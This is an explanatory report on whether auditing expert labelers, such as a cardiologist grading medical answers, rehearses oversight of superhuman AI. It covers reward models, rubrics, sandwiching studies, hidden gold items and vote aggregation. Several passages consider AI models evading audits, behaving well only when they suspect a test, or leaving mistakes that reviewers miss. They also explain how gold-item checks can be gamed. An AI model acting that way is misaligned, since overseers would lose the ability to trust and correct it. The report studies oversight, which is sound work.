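# Whether auditing human expert labelers is a useful rehearsal for overseeing superhuman AI

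## Expert labelers and the researchers who check them

Expert labelers are specialists, such as doctors, lawyers, physicists and software engineers, whom AI developers pay to write, compare or grade the material used to train and test their models. The researchers who receive this work must decide whether to trust it, though they often know much less about its subject than the labeler does. Some people who work on AI safety see this as practice for the harder problem of supervising an AI that knows more than any human. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on what labelers do and what exactly the researchers lack.

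### How human judgments train a model

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent and knowledgeable, but it does not reliably give good answers rather than merely likely ones. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely.

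In mathematics and programming, software can often supply the scores by comparing a final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. Most professional work can't be scored this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, concludes that training on automatic checks fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can verify whether the work is correct. People have to provide the training signal for those tasks, and *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant ways of collecting it.

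In a comparison, the labeler reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Many thousands of such choices train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the choices like this:

probability that a labeler prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, a labeler is equally likely to choose either one. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. The developer fits the scores to the labelers' recorded choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. The scores therefore reflect whatever influenced those choices. If labelers tended to pick the longer answer, the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues,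 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and labelers' biases among the superficial features that such models pick up.

A rubric is a written list of grading criteria, each with a weight. Another language model usually checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that covers the essential point and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. Rubrics are attractive because an expert can write the criteria once and a machine can apply them to any number of answers, but the machine also applies any mistake in the criteria to all of those answers.

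Gunjal and colleagues also measured how much the expert's knowledge contributes. They trained a small model on medical questions with rubrics from three sources and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The model scored 32.0% with rubrics that a language model wrote unaided, 35.9% when the language model could consult a reference answer, and 34.8% with rubrics written by people. The expert knowledge helped, but it made little difference whether a person or a machine turned it into rubrics. The models were small even for 2025, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current ones.

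Early chatbots learned largely from general crowd workers, which was reasonable enough when the task was to say which of two everyday replies was clearer or more polite. As the models improved, more of their remaining mistakes were ones only a specialist would notice, such as an error about a drug interaction or an indemnity clause. A layperson comparing two answers on such subjects can judge little except how they sound. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) leaves crowd workers out of its comparisons because their labels on specialist material might not be good enough to be worth comparing with.

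### The trade in 2026

Specialist labeling has become a large business, run mostly through brokers that recruit experts and sell their work to AI developers. The best known is Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026, twice the figure of a year earlier. Its chief executive said that annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June, and the company says its network has more than 5 million experts. Far fewer seem to be working at any one time. In February, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reported that Mercor was paying around 30,000 people by the hour, including lawyers, doctors, financial consultants, cooks and osteopaths, often to work for clients such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

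Mercor has many rivals. Advisor Perspectives names Surge AI and Turing, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates, and its annualized revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion within months, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Even on Prolific, a general British platform for data work, experts now make up 30% of participants, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

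Pay varies widely. The same Bloomberg report found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. Radiologists could earn up to $375, according to a Financial Times profile of Mercor that Ben's Bites summarized. At the low end, Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*, found listings for bilingual workers at $10. Mercor's average was $86 an hour in that account and $95 in the Financial Times profile, and both put total payments at about $2 million a day. For 30,000 people, that is less than an hour of paid work each per day, so for most of them this must be a side job or an intermittent one. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes a fairly typical worker, Melania Poonacha, a pediatric hospitalist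 in San Francisco who spends ten hours a week on this work.

Some expert labelers grade a model's attempt at a financial memo or a legal brief against a rubric. Others write the rubric, a task Advisor Perspectives compares to designing a bar exam, or write the ideal answer. Strict non-disclosure agreements cover the work, and labelers often do not know whose model they are training.

Expert labelers may know more than the people directly above them. Longreads, introducing an essay by a screenwriter named Fowler, describes her as "managed by recent graduates". Between February and April 2026 she went through seven projects on four platforms, sometimes waiting in a video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. This is one screenwriter's experience, and it may not carry over to fields such as medicine. But junior generalists could easily end up passing or rejecting the work of senior specialists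 in any field where expertise is scarce and expensive.

### A researcher and a cardiologist

Imagine a researcher at an AI company who has no medical training. Her project needs comparisons of medical answers, and a broker has found her a cardiologist. One question comes from a 70-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes. Fourteen months ago he received a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. He takes an anticoagulant to prevent a stroke and clopidogrel to stop clots from forming in the stent, and he asks whether he still needs both.

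Answer A is to keep taking both, because stopping heart medication can be dangerous. Answer B is to ask his doctor about stopping the second drug, because after a year it mainly adds a risk of bleeding, so most patients like him do better on the anticoagulant alone. The cardiologist chooses B.

To the researcher, A looks like the careful answer. She searches and finds that clinical guidelines favor B for most such patients, which reassures her. Now suppose the cardiologist had chosen A instead. He might have been careless, or have learned his practice before the guidelines changed. He might also have noticed something further down in the patient's message, such as an earlier clot in a stent, that makes the second drug worth its risks for this man. In each case, the researcher would see only the letter A.

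She is trying to carry out an *audit*, a check on whether an expert labeler's work is correct and done in good faith. Good faith needs checking too, because a competent cardiologist can still rush or paste in a chatbot's opinion. The obvious way to audit him would be to use *gold labels*, answers that a project treats as correct and uses to score everyone else's. If she had gold labels for two hundred questions like this one, she could count his errors.

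But the researcher cannot write the gold labels herself, because labeling the stent question takes the judgment she hired the cardiologist for. The guideline gives her the usual answer, but a project that wanted only usual answers would not have needed him. She could pay a second cardiologist to write the gold labels, as some projects do, but she cannot grade that person's work either. If the two doctors agree, she should be somewhat more confident but not certain, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, raters can agree closely because they all respond to the same surface cues.

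A gold label therefore differs from *ground truth*, which is the correct answer, known independently of the person or model being examined. The literature often uses the two terms interchangeably. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* scores models against "ground-truth labels provided by human expert annotators". In this report's terms, those are gold labels, and they are as good as the annotators were. For the man with the stent, ground truth would be which treatment serves him better, which may never be known.

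Researchers can sometimes get something close to ground truth by setting the quality ranking of the work in advance. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks from commercial legal practice and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write each document at three intended levels of quality. Practicing attorneys then judged the documents, both by comparing pairs and by scoring against rubrics. The pooled comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation for the rubric scores was only 0.150, and they took more than twice as long to collect.

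Single judgments matched the intended order much less often. One attorney's comparison matched it about 67% of the time, and rubric scores about 54% of the time, only slightly above chance. A researcher who used the intended order as her answer key would have marked an experienced lawyer wrong on about one comparison in three. Some of those would be real mistakes, but others could be faults in the key, because a model asked for a weaker memo may not write one that is weaker in every way a lawyer cares about. Although comparisons did better than rubrics here, they give an auditor less to work with. A rubric score records which criteria the labeler thought an answer had met, while a comparison records a preference without a reason. Yang and colleagues note that comparisons become even harder to audit once a project has aggregated them into rankings.

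### Knowing more than the researcher, and knowing more than anyone

A *knowledge gap*, like the one between the researcher and the cardiologist, is the difference between what an overseer knows about a task and what the person or model she oversees knows about it. *Scalable oversight* means methods of supervising AI on tasks where it may know or do more than its supervisors. The word "scalable" reflects the hope that these methods will keep working as models improve.

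Two quite different situations fit that description, and they are easy to confuse. In the first, the cardiologist knows more than this researcher but not more than everyone else. Other cardiologists could review his choices, argue with him and catch some of his errors. She lacks a good answer key, but she could pay them to write one, though it would contain some mistakes. The same is true of a model that is better than her at cardiology but that a panel of heart specialists could still correct.

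A *superhuman* model is one that is better at a task than the best human experts. If a model were superhuman at choosing treatments for heart patients, the panel would be in the researcher's position too. When the specialists disagreed with the model, they would often be wrong, and they would have no dependable way of telling when. Patients' outcomes might still provide some ground truth, but they would come late and rarely settle a single case. A model can also be superhuman at one task and mediocre at the next, so an overseer may be able to judge its work on one but not the other.

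Researchers can test an oversight method by asking outside experts to grade the results, as in sandwiching experiments, but only while the task is within the range of human knowledge. Beyond that range, no one is qualified to do the grading. Experience with auditing cardiologists would help there only if something about checking people who know more than you stays the same without outside experts.

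The question is whether learning to audit human experts makes researchers better at overseeing superhuman AI. One objection is that hiring experts stops working once models surpass the best people available for hire. Another is that paid experts mostly cooperate with the people who check them, and a model might not.

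## The argument for treating expert audits as practice

The argument that auditing experts is good practice for overseeing superhuman AI has four premises:

1. A researcher who audits an expert labeler often cannot check the work directly, because she lacks the knowledge that went into it.
2. People who oversee superhuman AI will face the same gap.
3. What works or fails between a researcher and an expert tells us something about what will work or fail between people and superhuman AI.
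4. AI developers already pay for expert labeling on a large scale, so the lessons are cheap.

If all of this holds, a developer that audits its experts only to clean up its training data is throwing away useful information.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who founded the research organization Ought, described the problem behind premises 1 and 2 in a talk on delegating open-ended work. He imagined someone deciding whether to get laser eye surgery who can consult any number of experts, all of whom care only about the score or payment they get for their answers. She can't judge the answers by waiting for results, which may be years away and hard to interpret. She also can't follow all of the experts' reasoning, because they know more than she does. Stuhlmüller argued that she faces the same problem whether the experts are people or machine-learning systems, though he considered treating an expert as a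 pure score-maximizer only a starting point.

People who call expert hiring a stopgap deny premise 2 because the researcher could consult other cardiologists, while the overseers of a superhuman model would have no one to ask. They also expect premise 4 to stop being true once models are better than the experts and developers no longer pay for expert labels. The other main objection, to premise 3, is that paid experts mostly cooperate and a model might not. A check that catches tired or careless doctors might miss a model that is trying to evade it.

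Premise 3 could fail even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training rewards a model for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Expert labelers want approval too, but they have had far less training in how to get it. A model may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is for. Years of auditing doctors would not prepare someone to look for that mistake.

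The size of the gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen also matters. In 2025 Engels and colleagues studied oversight in four games, including a debate and a hunt for hidden flaws in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. A cardiologist knows far more about cardiology than the researcher auditing him, but they reason in much the same way, and with enough time she could follow most of his explanations, so a method that works between them has passed a fairly easy test.

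Premise 4 may be too modest. Yondon Fu argues in *Supervising unreliable experts* that large parts of the economy already depend on supervising people who know more than their supervisors. Fu counts every specialist as an unreliable expert because everyone makes mistakes. Organizations cope through reporting lines, peer review, retrospectives and red-team exercises, in which colleagues attack work to find its weak points. Fu sees overseeing AI models as the same problem. If Fu is right, anyone looking for lessons could start with the record of ordinary management.

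But that record comes mostly from organizations that eventually find out whether the product sold or the bridge stood up. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that businesses have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Unlike ordinary management, labeling projects provide thousands of similar, recorded judgments from people whom the researcher can assign to tasks at random. The lessons may not reach many people outside these projects, though, because non-disclosure agreements cover the work.

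### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed a more controlled way to practice. She argued that if we will eventually need to supervise models that know more than anyone, we should start with models that know more than some people. She wanted research on making AI do what people intend to progress as engineering often does, by building prototypes and improving them. She expected success to depend partly on mundane details, such as how to choose and train judges, combine their answers and check their quality. Labeling projects deal with those details every day. She also hoped that researchers would run into serious problems, including models that only pretend to be helpful, while the models were still too weak to do catastrophic harm.

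Cotra's proposal, *sandwiching*, places a model between two groups of people, one worse than the model at some task and one better. For example, people who cannot program might try to train a coding model as well as professional engineers could. They may use any method, as long as they get no help from the engineers and read nothing that engineers have written. Once they are satisfied, the engineers examine the result, and if it is poor, the researchers change the method and try again. The aim is a method reliable enough that non-experts succeed the first time, because no more skilled group will be available to check a superhuman model. Cotra thought that a method that had worked across several subjects and levels of skill would probably keep working when models became slightly better than the best humans.

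Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to try a version of this, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered questions with help from a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes. Some of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test drawn largely from practice exams, many of which require specialist knowledge. The rest came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Reading such a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they needed the model to find information in it for them.

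The labeling company Surge AI recruited ten participants, five for each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting freely with the model and another 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had done so well unaided (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that the model had little to offer. The others scored as follows:

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
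| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% (no time limit) |

People scored much higher working with the model than they or the model did alone. But their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Even when the pooled vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

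The experiment was also easier than the one Cotra had described. It used an answer key instead of experts, and participants could talk to the model but not retrain it. They learned the correct answer after each question, feedback that no one overseeing a superhuman model will get. Learning the answers helped them discover good tactics, such as asking the model for individual facts before asking for its overall opinion.

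Later results have been less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the MMLU conversations and found that people were less likely to be right if they had sent the model more than one message. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Harder questions might also have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. In either case, the high scores need not reflect skill at questioning a model, and people's existing knowledge will help them less as models improve.

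Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people. They chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to a model and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's first answer every time.

Researchers have also looked for harder questions. One set they use is GPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), GPQA's creators hoped it would allow realistic oversight experiments.

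*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applied sandwiching to web development. Its system asks a non-expert a series of small multiple-choice questions and turns the replies into a specification for a website. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the specification met 55% of the user's actual requirements, up from 36% after an ordinary conversation. But Gemini's specification met 46% with no conversation, so most of the apparent gain came from choosing a weak comparison. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose only from 60% with no conversation to 62%. In the main test, language models played the non-experts and did the grading, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would do.

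### Who is left to grade the result

An expert audit looks like sandwiching with a person in place of the model, except that the top slice is usually missing.

| | Expert audit | Sandwiching | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | A researcher who knows less about the subject | Non-experts who get no help from experts | People, perhaps with help from other AI models |
| Who or what do they oversee? | An expert labeler | A model that is better than the non-experts but not the experts | A model that is better than the best experts |
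| Who holds ground truth? | Often nobody, though other experts could write gold labels for a fee | Nobody inside the process; outside experts or an answer key stand in for it at the end | Nobody, for most tasks |

In sandwiching, experts stay out of the process until they grade the outcome. In an audit, the experts' own work is under examination, and often nobody more expert is available to check the auditor's conclusions. Bowman and colleagues could measure how often their participants were right only because they had an answer key. A researcher who audits a cardiologist's labels can reach the wrong conclusion and never find out. Her position is closer to that of someone overseeing superhuman AI, but it is a bad position to learn from, because people who practice without feedback may not improve.

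A developer could fix this by paying senior cardiologists to grade a sample of the labeler's decisions. The audit would then be a proper sandwiching experiment with a person in the middle, much like the all-human experiments in which people play the part of the AI. But the lessons would no longer be nearly free, because the developer was already going to pay the labeler and would now have to pay the senior cardiologists too.

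### Knowing less and being unable to check

Premise 2 treats the gap as one of knowledge, which assumes that people can never check the work of someone who knows more than they do. Often they can't, but sometimes they can, and sometimes they can't check the work of someone who knows no more than they do.

Mathematical proof is an exception because someone can check a proof without being clever enough to find it. Anthropic's announcement *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how its model Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. An overseer has to check that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem, but doesn't have to follow the argument. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right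 answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, have no clear criteria.

Developers hire experts mainly for work that software can't score, so most expert audits already cover the fuzzy tasks where overseers of superhuman AI will need the most help. Overseers would have little need to practice on experts if software could check the AI's work, as it could for a superhuman mathematician that wrote only formal proofs.

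People can also judge some things they could not make. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, gives the examples of film critics, who judge camera work without operating a camera, and wine critics, who rate vintages they could not have produced. Similarly, the researcher may notice that a doctor's explanation contradicts itself without knowing which treatment is right.

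*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks too broad for any single expert. It relies on complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer instead of picking the right one. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the heart is not the problem. With enough of these labels, researchers can estimate an AI system's accuracy without a full answer key.

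When one cardiologist audits another, they know about the same amount, but the audit can still fail because the auditor is in a hurry or learned the same outdated practice. Fact-checking, too, often takes more patience than expertise, and people are not especially good at it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's model Gemini. The average person was right 75.1% of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI rater was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%.

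An overseer who understands everything she reads can still fail because there is too much to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, warn that the amount of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Auditing experts is reasonable practice for this problem, because a researcher with thousands of labels can only check a sample. But she would be practicing how to choose the sample, not how to judge work she does not understand.

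Premise 2 is therefore more plausible if it covers only fuzzy tasks on which overseers cannot recognize a good answer. That would include choosing a treatment for the man with the stent, but would exclude much of what people will want from superhuman AI.

### What "useful" could mean

Even if all four premises hold, people who call expert audits useful practice may have different benefits in mind. Audits might provide evidence that an oversight method works, reveal ways it fails, make the people involved more skilled, or leave behind tools and procedures.

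Evidence that a method works is the hardest of these to get, because it requires an independent grade and a fair comparison. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues would have looked like a success to anyone who did not know how well the model scored on its own. Most audits produce no such scores, so unless the developer pays for outside graders, an audit that seems to go well is weak evidence that its method works.

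Failures are easier to learn from, because a single well-understood case can be enough. Recchia and colleagues later gave 106 freelancers an AI's answers to 48 questions and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The researcher may have made the same mistake when she looked up the guidelines on stents and felt reassured. If a second doctor then showed her that the label was wrong, she would have learned something about her own habits that could matter just as much when she checks a model's work.

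Most people think of practice as building a skill, and overseeing work seems to be a different skill from doing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people with relevant expertise oversaw an AI that graded tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. A researcher who audits a cardiologist can't do the cardiologist's work herself, so she has to look for another approach from the start.

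Another benefit, according to Fu, is that supervisors gradually learn enough about the subject to recognize patterns and ask better questions. This would make the researcher better at auditing cardiologists, but partly by narrowing the knowledge gap. She might not be able to narrow it much with a superhuman model.

Tools and procedures could remain in use after a developer stops hiring experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, 2026) describes how to turn the reasoning of a network of experts into written standards that an automated judge can apply continuously. When measured against the experts' consensus on questions of neutrality, the judge had an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect accuracy. That consensus is only the answer treated as correct, and a developer that kept using such a judge on a superhuman model would be judging the model by the standards of people it had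 surpassed.

A tool that helps raters at first may stop helping as they improve. Jain and colleagues gave their raters an AI assistant that showed search results and quotations but not its verdict. When these raters judged the sentences that the AI rater was unsure about and the AI rater judged the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%, better than either achieved alone. But as the raters gained practice, the assistant stopped helping them, and versions that also offered opinions began to make them worse. Developers could easily miss this in a short experiment, but a labeling project that lasts for months gives them a chance to notice it.

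For now, labeling projects are one of the few places where a developer could try a scalable oversight method on real work done by people who know more than their overseers. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI developer has used such a method in production.

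## How researchers check experts whose work they cannot grade

The researcher can't tell whether the cardiologist's answers are right, but she can still check him. She can mix questions with known answers into his work, put the same question to several doctors, pay another doctor to review him, make him write down his reasons, or set his pay so that honest work earns the most. Because she doesn't know cardiology, each check relies on an assumption about cardiologists, and some of these assumptions would be much harder to defend for a superhuman model.

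### Hidden gold items

A *hidden gold item* is a task with a known answer that a researcher mixes, unmarked, into real work. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a typical arrangement at the medical AI company Qure.ai. Three annotators transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them and list the symptoms and diseases that callers mention. Each batch contains 30 recordings. Trusted people such as doctors have already worked through three of them, but the annotator doesn't know which three. Software compares the annotator's versions with the trusted ones and keeps a running score. A reviewer accepts each of the other 27 or sends it back with comments.

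Since any item might be a test, the annotator has a reason to be careful with all of them. Suppose the cardiologist works under the same arrangement and fakes a random 20% of his items, getting every faked item wrong and every other item right. He passes ten hidden gold items only if he faked none of them, and the probability of that is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With 30 gold items, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

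Those figures slightly overstate how well the method works. When the task is to pick the better of two answers, a guess is right half the time, so he would pass all ten items about 35% of the time. The researcher also can't require a perfect score, because an honest doctor who answers 95% of such questions correctly would get one only 60% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the expert may not fake answers at random. If he fakes only the questions that are too hard for the researcher to have gold labels for, he passes every time, however many gold items she adds. He doesn't need to know which items are tests, only which ones she could plausibly have answers to. An honest doctor who is excellent on routine cases and poor on unusual ones would get the same perfect score.

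Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that good test questions have certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, they compared two kinds of test question. One kind contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The other kind was an ordinary comparison for which a reward model had very high confidence. Annotators who got all the ordinary comparisons right did better on the rest of their work than those who missed at least one. The gap was smaller for the questions with instructions, which are easy to recognize as tests.

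For expert work, the two requirements conflict. The questions with the most certain answers tend to be easy, but the developer hired the cardiologist for the hard ones. Choosing test questions with a reward model makes this worse, because the questions with the highest model confidence are those on which the developer least needs the cardiologist's opinion.

Liu and colleagues also modeled how annotators respond to the test when a company pays a bonus to anyone whose estimated effort exceeds a threshold. If people's effort were fixed, the randomness in who gets the bonus would shrink exponentially as the company added test questions. But people who know about the threshold can save effort by staying only just above it, where luck still matters. The variance of the outcome then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 10 questions to 100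 reduces it by a factor of about 4.5. A researcher who calculates the power of her test as if the cardiologist's effort were fixed, as in the 11% figure, will be too confident in the test.

Researchers can make gold items without knowing much about the subject by adding errors to existing sentences. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this with sentences from AI-written research reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. They only had to confirm that the change had made the sentence wrong, which is much easier than checking whether an arbitrary sentence is right. They also selected some narrow claims that a cited source clearly supported.

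They then asked PhD-level specialists to check reports answering questions in their own fields. Each had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. A quarter of the claims were hidden gold items. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 60.8% of the gold items right.

That startlingly low figure probably overstates how often the specialists were wrong in general. Of the 143 gold items in the test set, 120 had planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. Only 27% of the other claims lacked support, so specialists who tended to accept whatever sounded plausible would have done better on those than on the gold items. Even so, experts working in their own fields, who knew about the tests, missed many errors planted by people with much less knowledge.

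Gold labels also mean less when the question is partly a matter of opinion. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) compared experts' gold labels on 350 chatbot conversations with the majority vote of a large, varied group of raters. The two disagreed about safety in 34% of the conversations, usually because the experts called a conversation unsafe and the majority did not. A project that scored raters against those labels would partly measure how much they thought like the company's safety staff.

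Nobody would have gold labels for the questions on which a superhuman model surpasses people. Planting errors would still work to some extent, since a researcher who deliberately breaks a proof knows that it is broken. But she can plant only the kinds of error she can think of, in work that people can produce. A perfect score would show that the model can find those errors and was willing to report them, at least when it might be facing a test. The score would be weak evidence about the model's answers to questions that no one else can answer.

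### Several experts on one question

If the researcher has no answer to compare with the cardiologist's, she can give the stent question to three cardiologists and go with the majority. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 61.4% of the time (0.85³) and exactly two are right 32.5% of the time (3 × 0.85² × 0.15), so the majority is right 93.9% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right 85% of the time, no more often than a single cardiologist.

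The doctors who err together would look better to her because they would agree on every question, while the independent doctors would be unanimous on only about 62%. Yet when the independent doctors did agree, they would be right 99.5% of the time. So the value of agreement depends almost entirely on why people agree, which the researcher can't tell from the answers. Cardiologists read the same textbooks and guidelines, and some may consult the same chatbot. Khan decided against relying on agreement at Qure.ai for this reason. Annotators can also agree on the wrong word because they all misheard the same muffled recording.

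Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic that allows for luck. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which applies to two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two cardiologists each recommend stopping the second drug for 90% of patients. If they gave those recommendations at random, they would still agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

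Correcting for chance agreement can make a big difference. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five specialists reviewed problems that an automated system had reported in written specifications of old business software. On the 18 reports that all five decided, pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was only 0.13. The reviewers disagreed partly because they had different ideas about which features of the old software a new specification should keep. Low agreement may therefore come from an unclear question rather than from careless or ignorant experts.

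High agreement among annotators doesn't establish that their labels are correct. In *Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators looked for 22 persuasion techniques in internet memes, and each week an expert on argumentation relabeled a sample of the same memes. The annotators' agreement with each other had no significant correlation with how closely their work matched the expert's. Individual annotators' average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 over the campaign. Discussion helped, and kappa was between 0.46 and 0.61 after pairs of annotators had met with a third person to settle their differences.

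A majority vote counts a brilliant cardiologist and a mediocre one equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how often each person errs without knowing any of the correct answers. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how often each labeler departs from the provisional answers, and in which direction.
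3. Work out the probability of each possible answer again, giving more weight to labelers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one cardiologist is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first picks A and the others pick B, and both answers were equally likely to begin with, the relative weights are 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 for A and 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 for B. The probability of A is about 89%, even though two of the three cardiologists picked B.

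The calculation assumes that once you know the correct answer to a question, one labeler's mistake doesn't change the chance that another is mistaken. If two of the three cardiologists paste in answers from the same chatbot, they will agree constantly, and the method will rate them as the accurate ones. The conscientious doctor who disagrees with them will get a high estimated error rate and a low weight. The calculation also assumes that labelers are right more often than wrong, because for a yes-or-no question, the same pattern of answers is equally consistent with everyone being mostly right and with everyone being mostly wrong.

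If a superhuman model joined the panel, the cardiologists would outvote it on questions where they share an outdated belief and the model knows better, and the Dawid–Skene estimates would count its correct answers as errors. Replacing the doctors with several models would avoid this, but copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes. Agreement on either panel would therefore be least informative on questions where the model knows more than the doctors, which is where a panel would be most useful for overseeing it.

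### A second expert and written reasons

The researcher might do better with a second opinion from another cardiologist. The second cardiologist can answer the question before seeing the first one's answer, or he can read that answer and say whether it seems right. Reading is much quicker, but it makes it easy to accept a plausible mistake.

It also makes omissions hard to see. Bassi and colleagues counted 706 labels that the expert thought were wrong, 193 cases where annotators had chosen the wrong technique for a piece of text, and 1,102 techniques that they had missed. The expert noticed the omissions because she relabeled the memes instead of only reading the annotators' labels. Weekly feedback noticeably reduced the wrong labels but had less effect on the missed ones. If the cardiologist overlooks the earlier clot in the patient's message, nothing in his answer will point to it, so a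 reviewer who reads only the answer will overlook it too.

Review by a second expert relies on that expert being at least as good as the first, taking enough time and not sharing the first expert's blind spots. If a model is better than every cardiologist, no human reviewer can meet the first condition. Another model could review its work, but someone would then have to check that model.

The researcher can also ask the cardiologist to explain his choice and cite his sources. This splits a judgment she can't make into several smaller ones, including some she can. If he cites a guideline, she can check whether it exists, contains the sentence he relies on, and was in force at the time. She may still be unable to tell whether it applies to this patient.

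Huang and colleagues tested how much an AI's evidence helps people who have the relevant expertise. After specialists had labeled the claims on their own, an AI agent checked the same claims. When it disagreed with a specialist's label, it presented its own verdict with evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. The specialists' accuracy on the gold items rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after one round and reached 90.9% after three rounds with progressively better agents.

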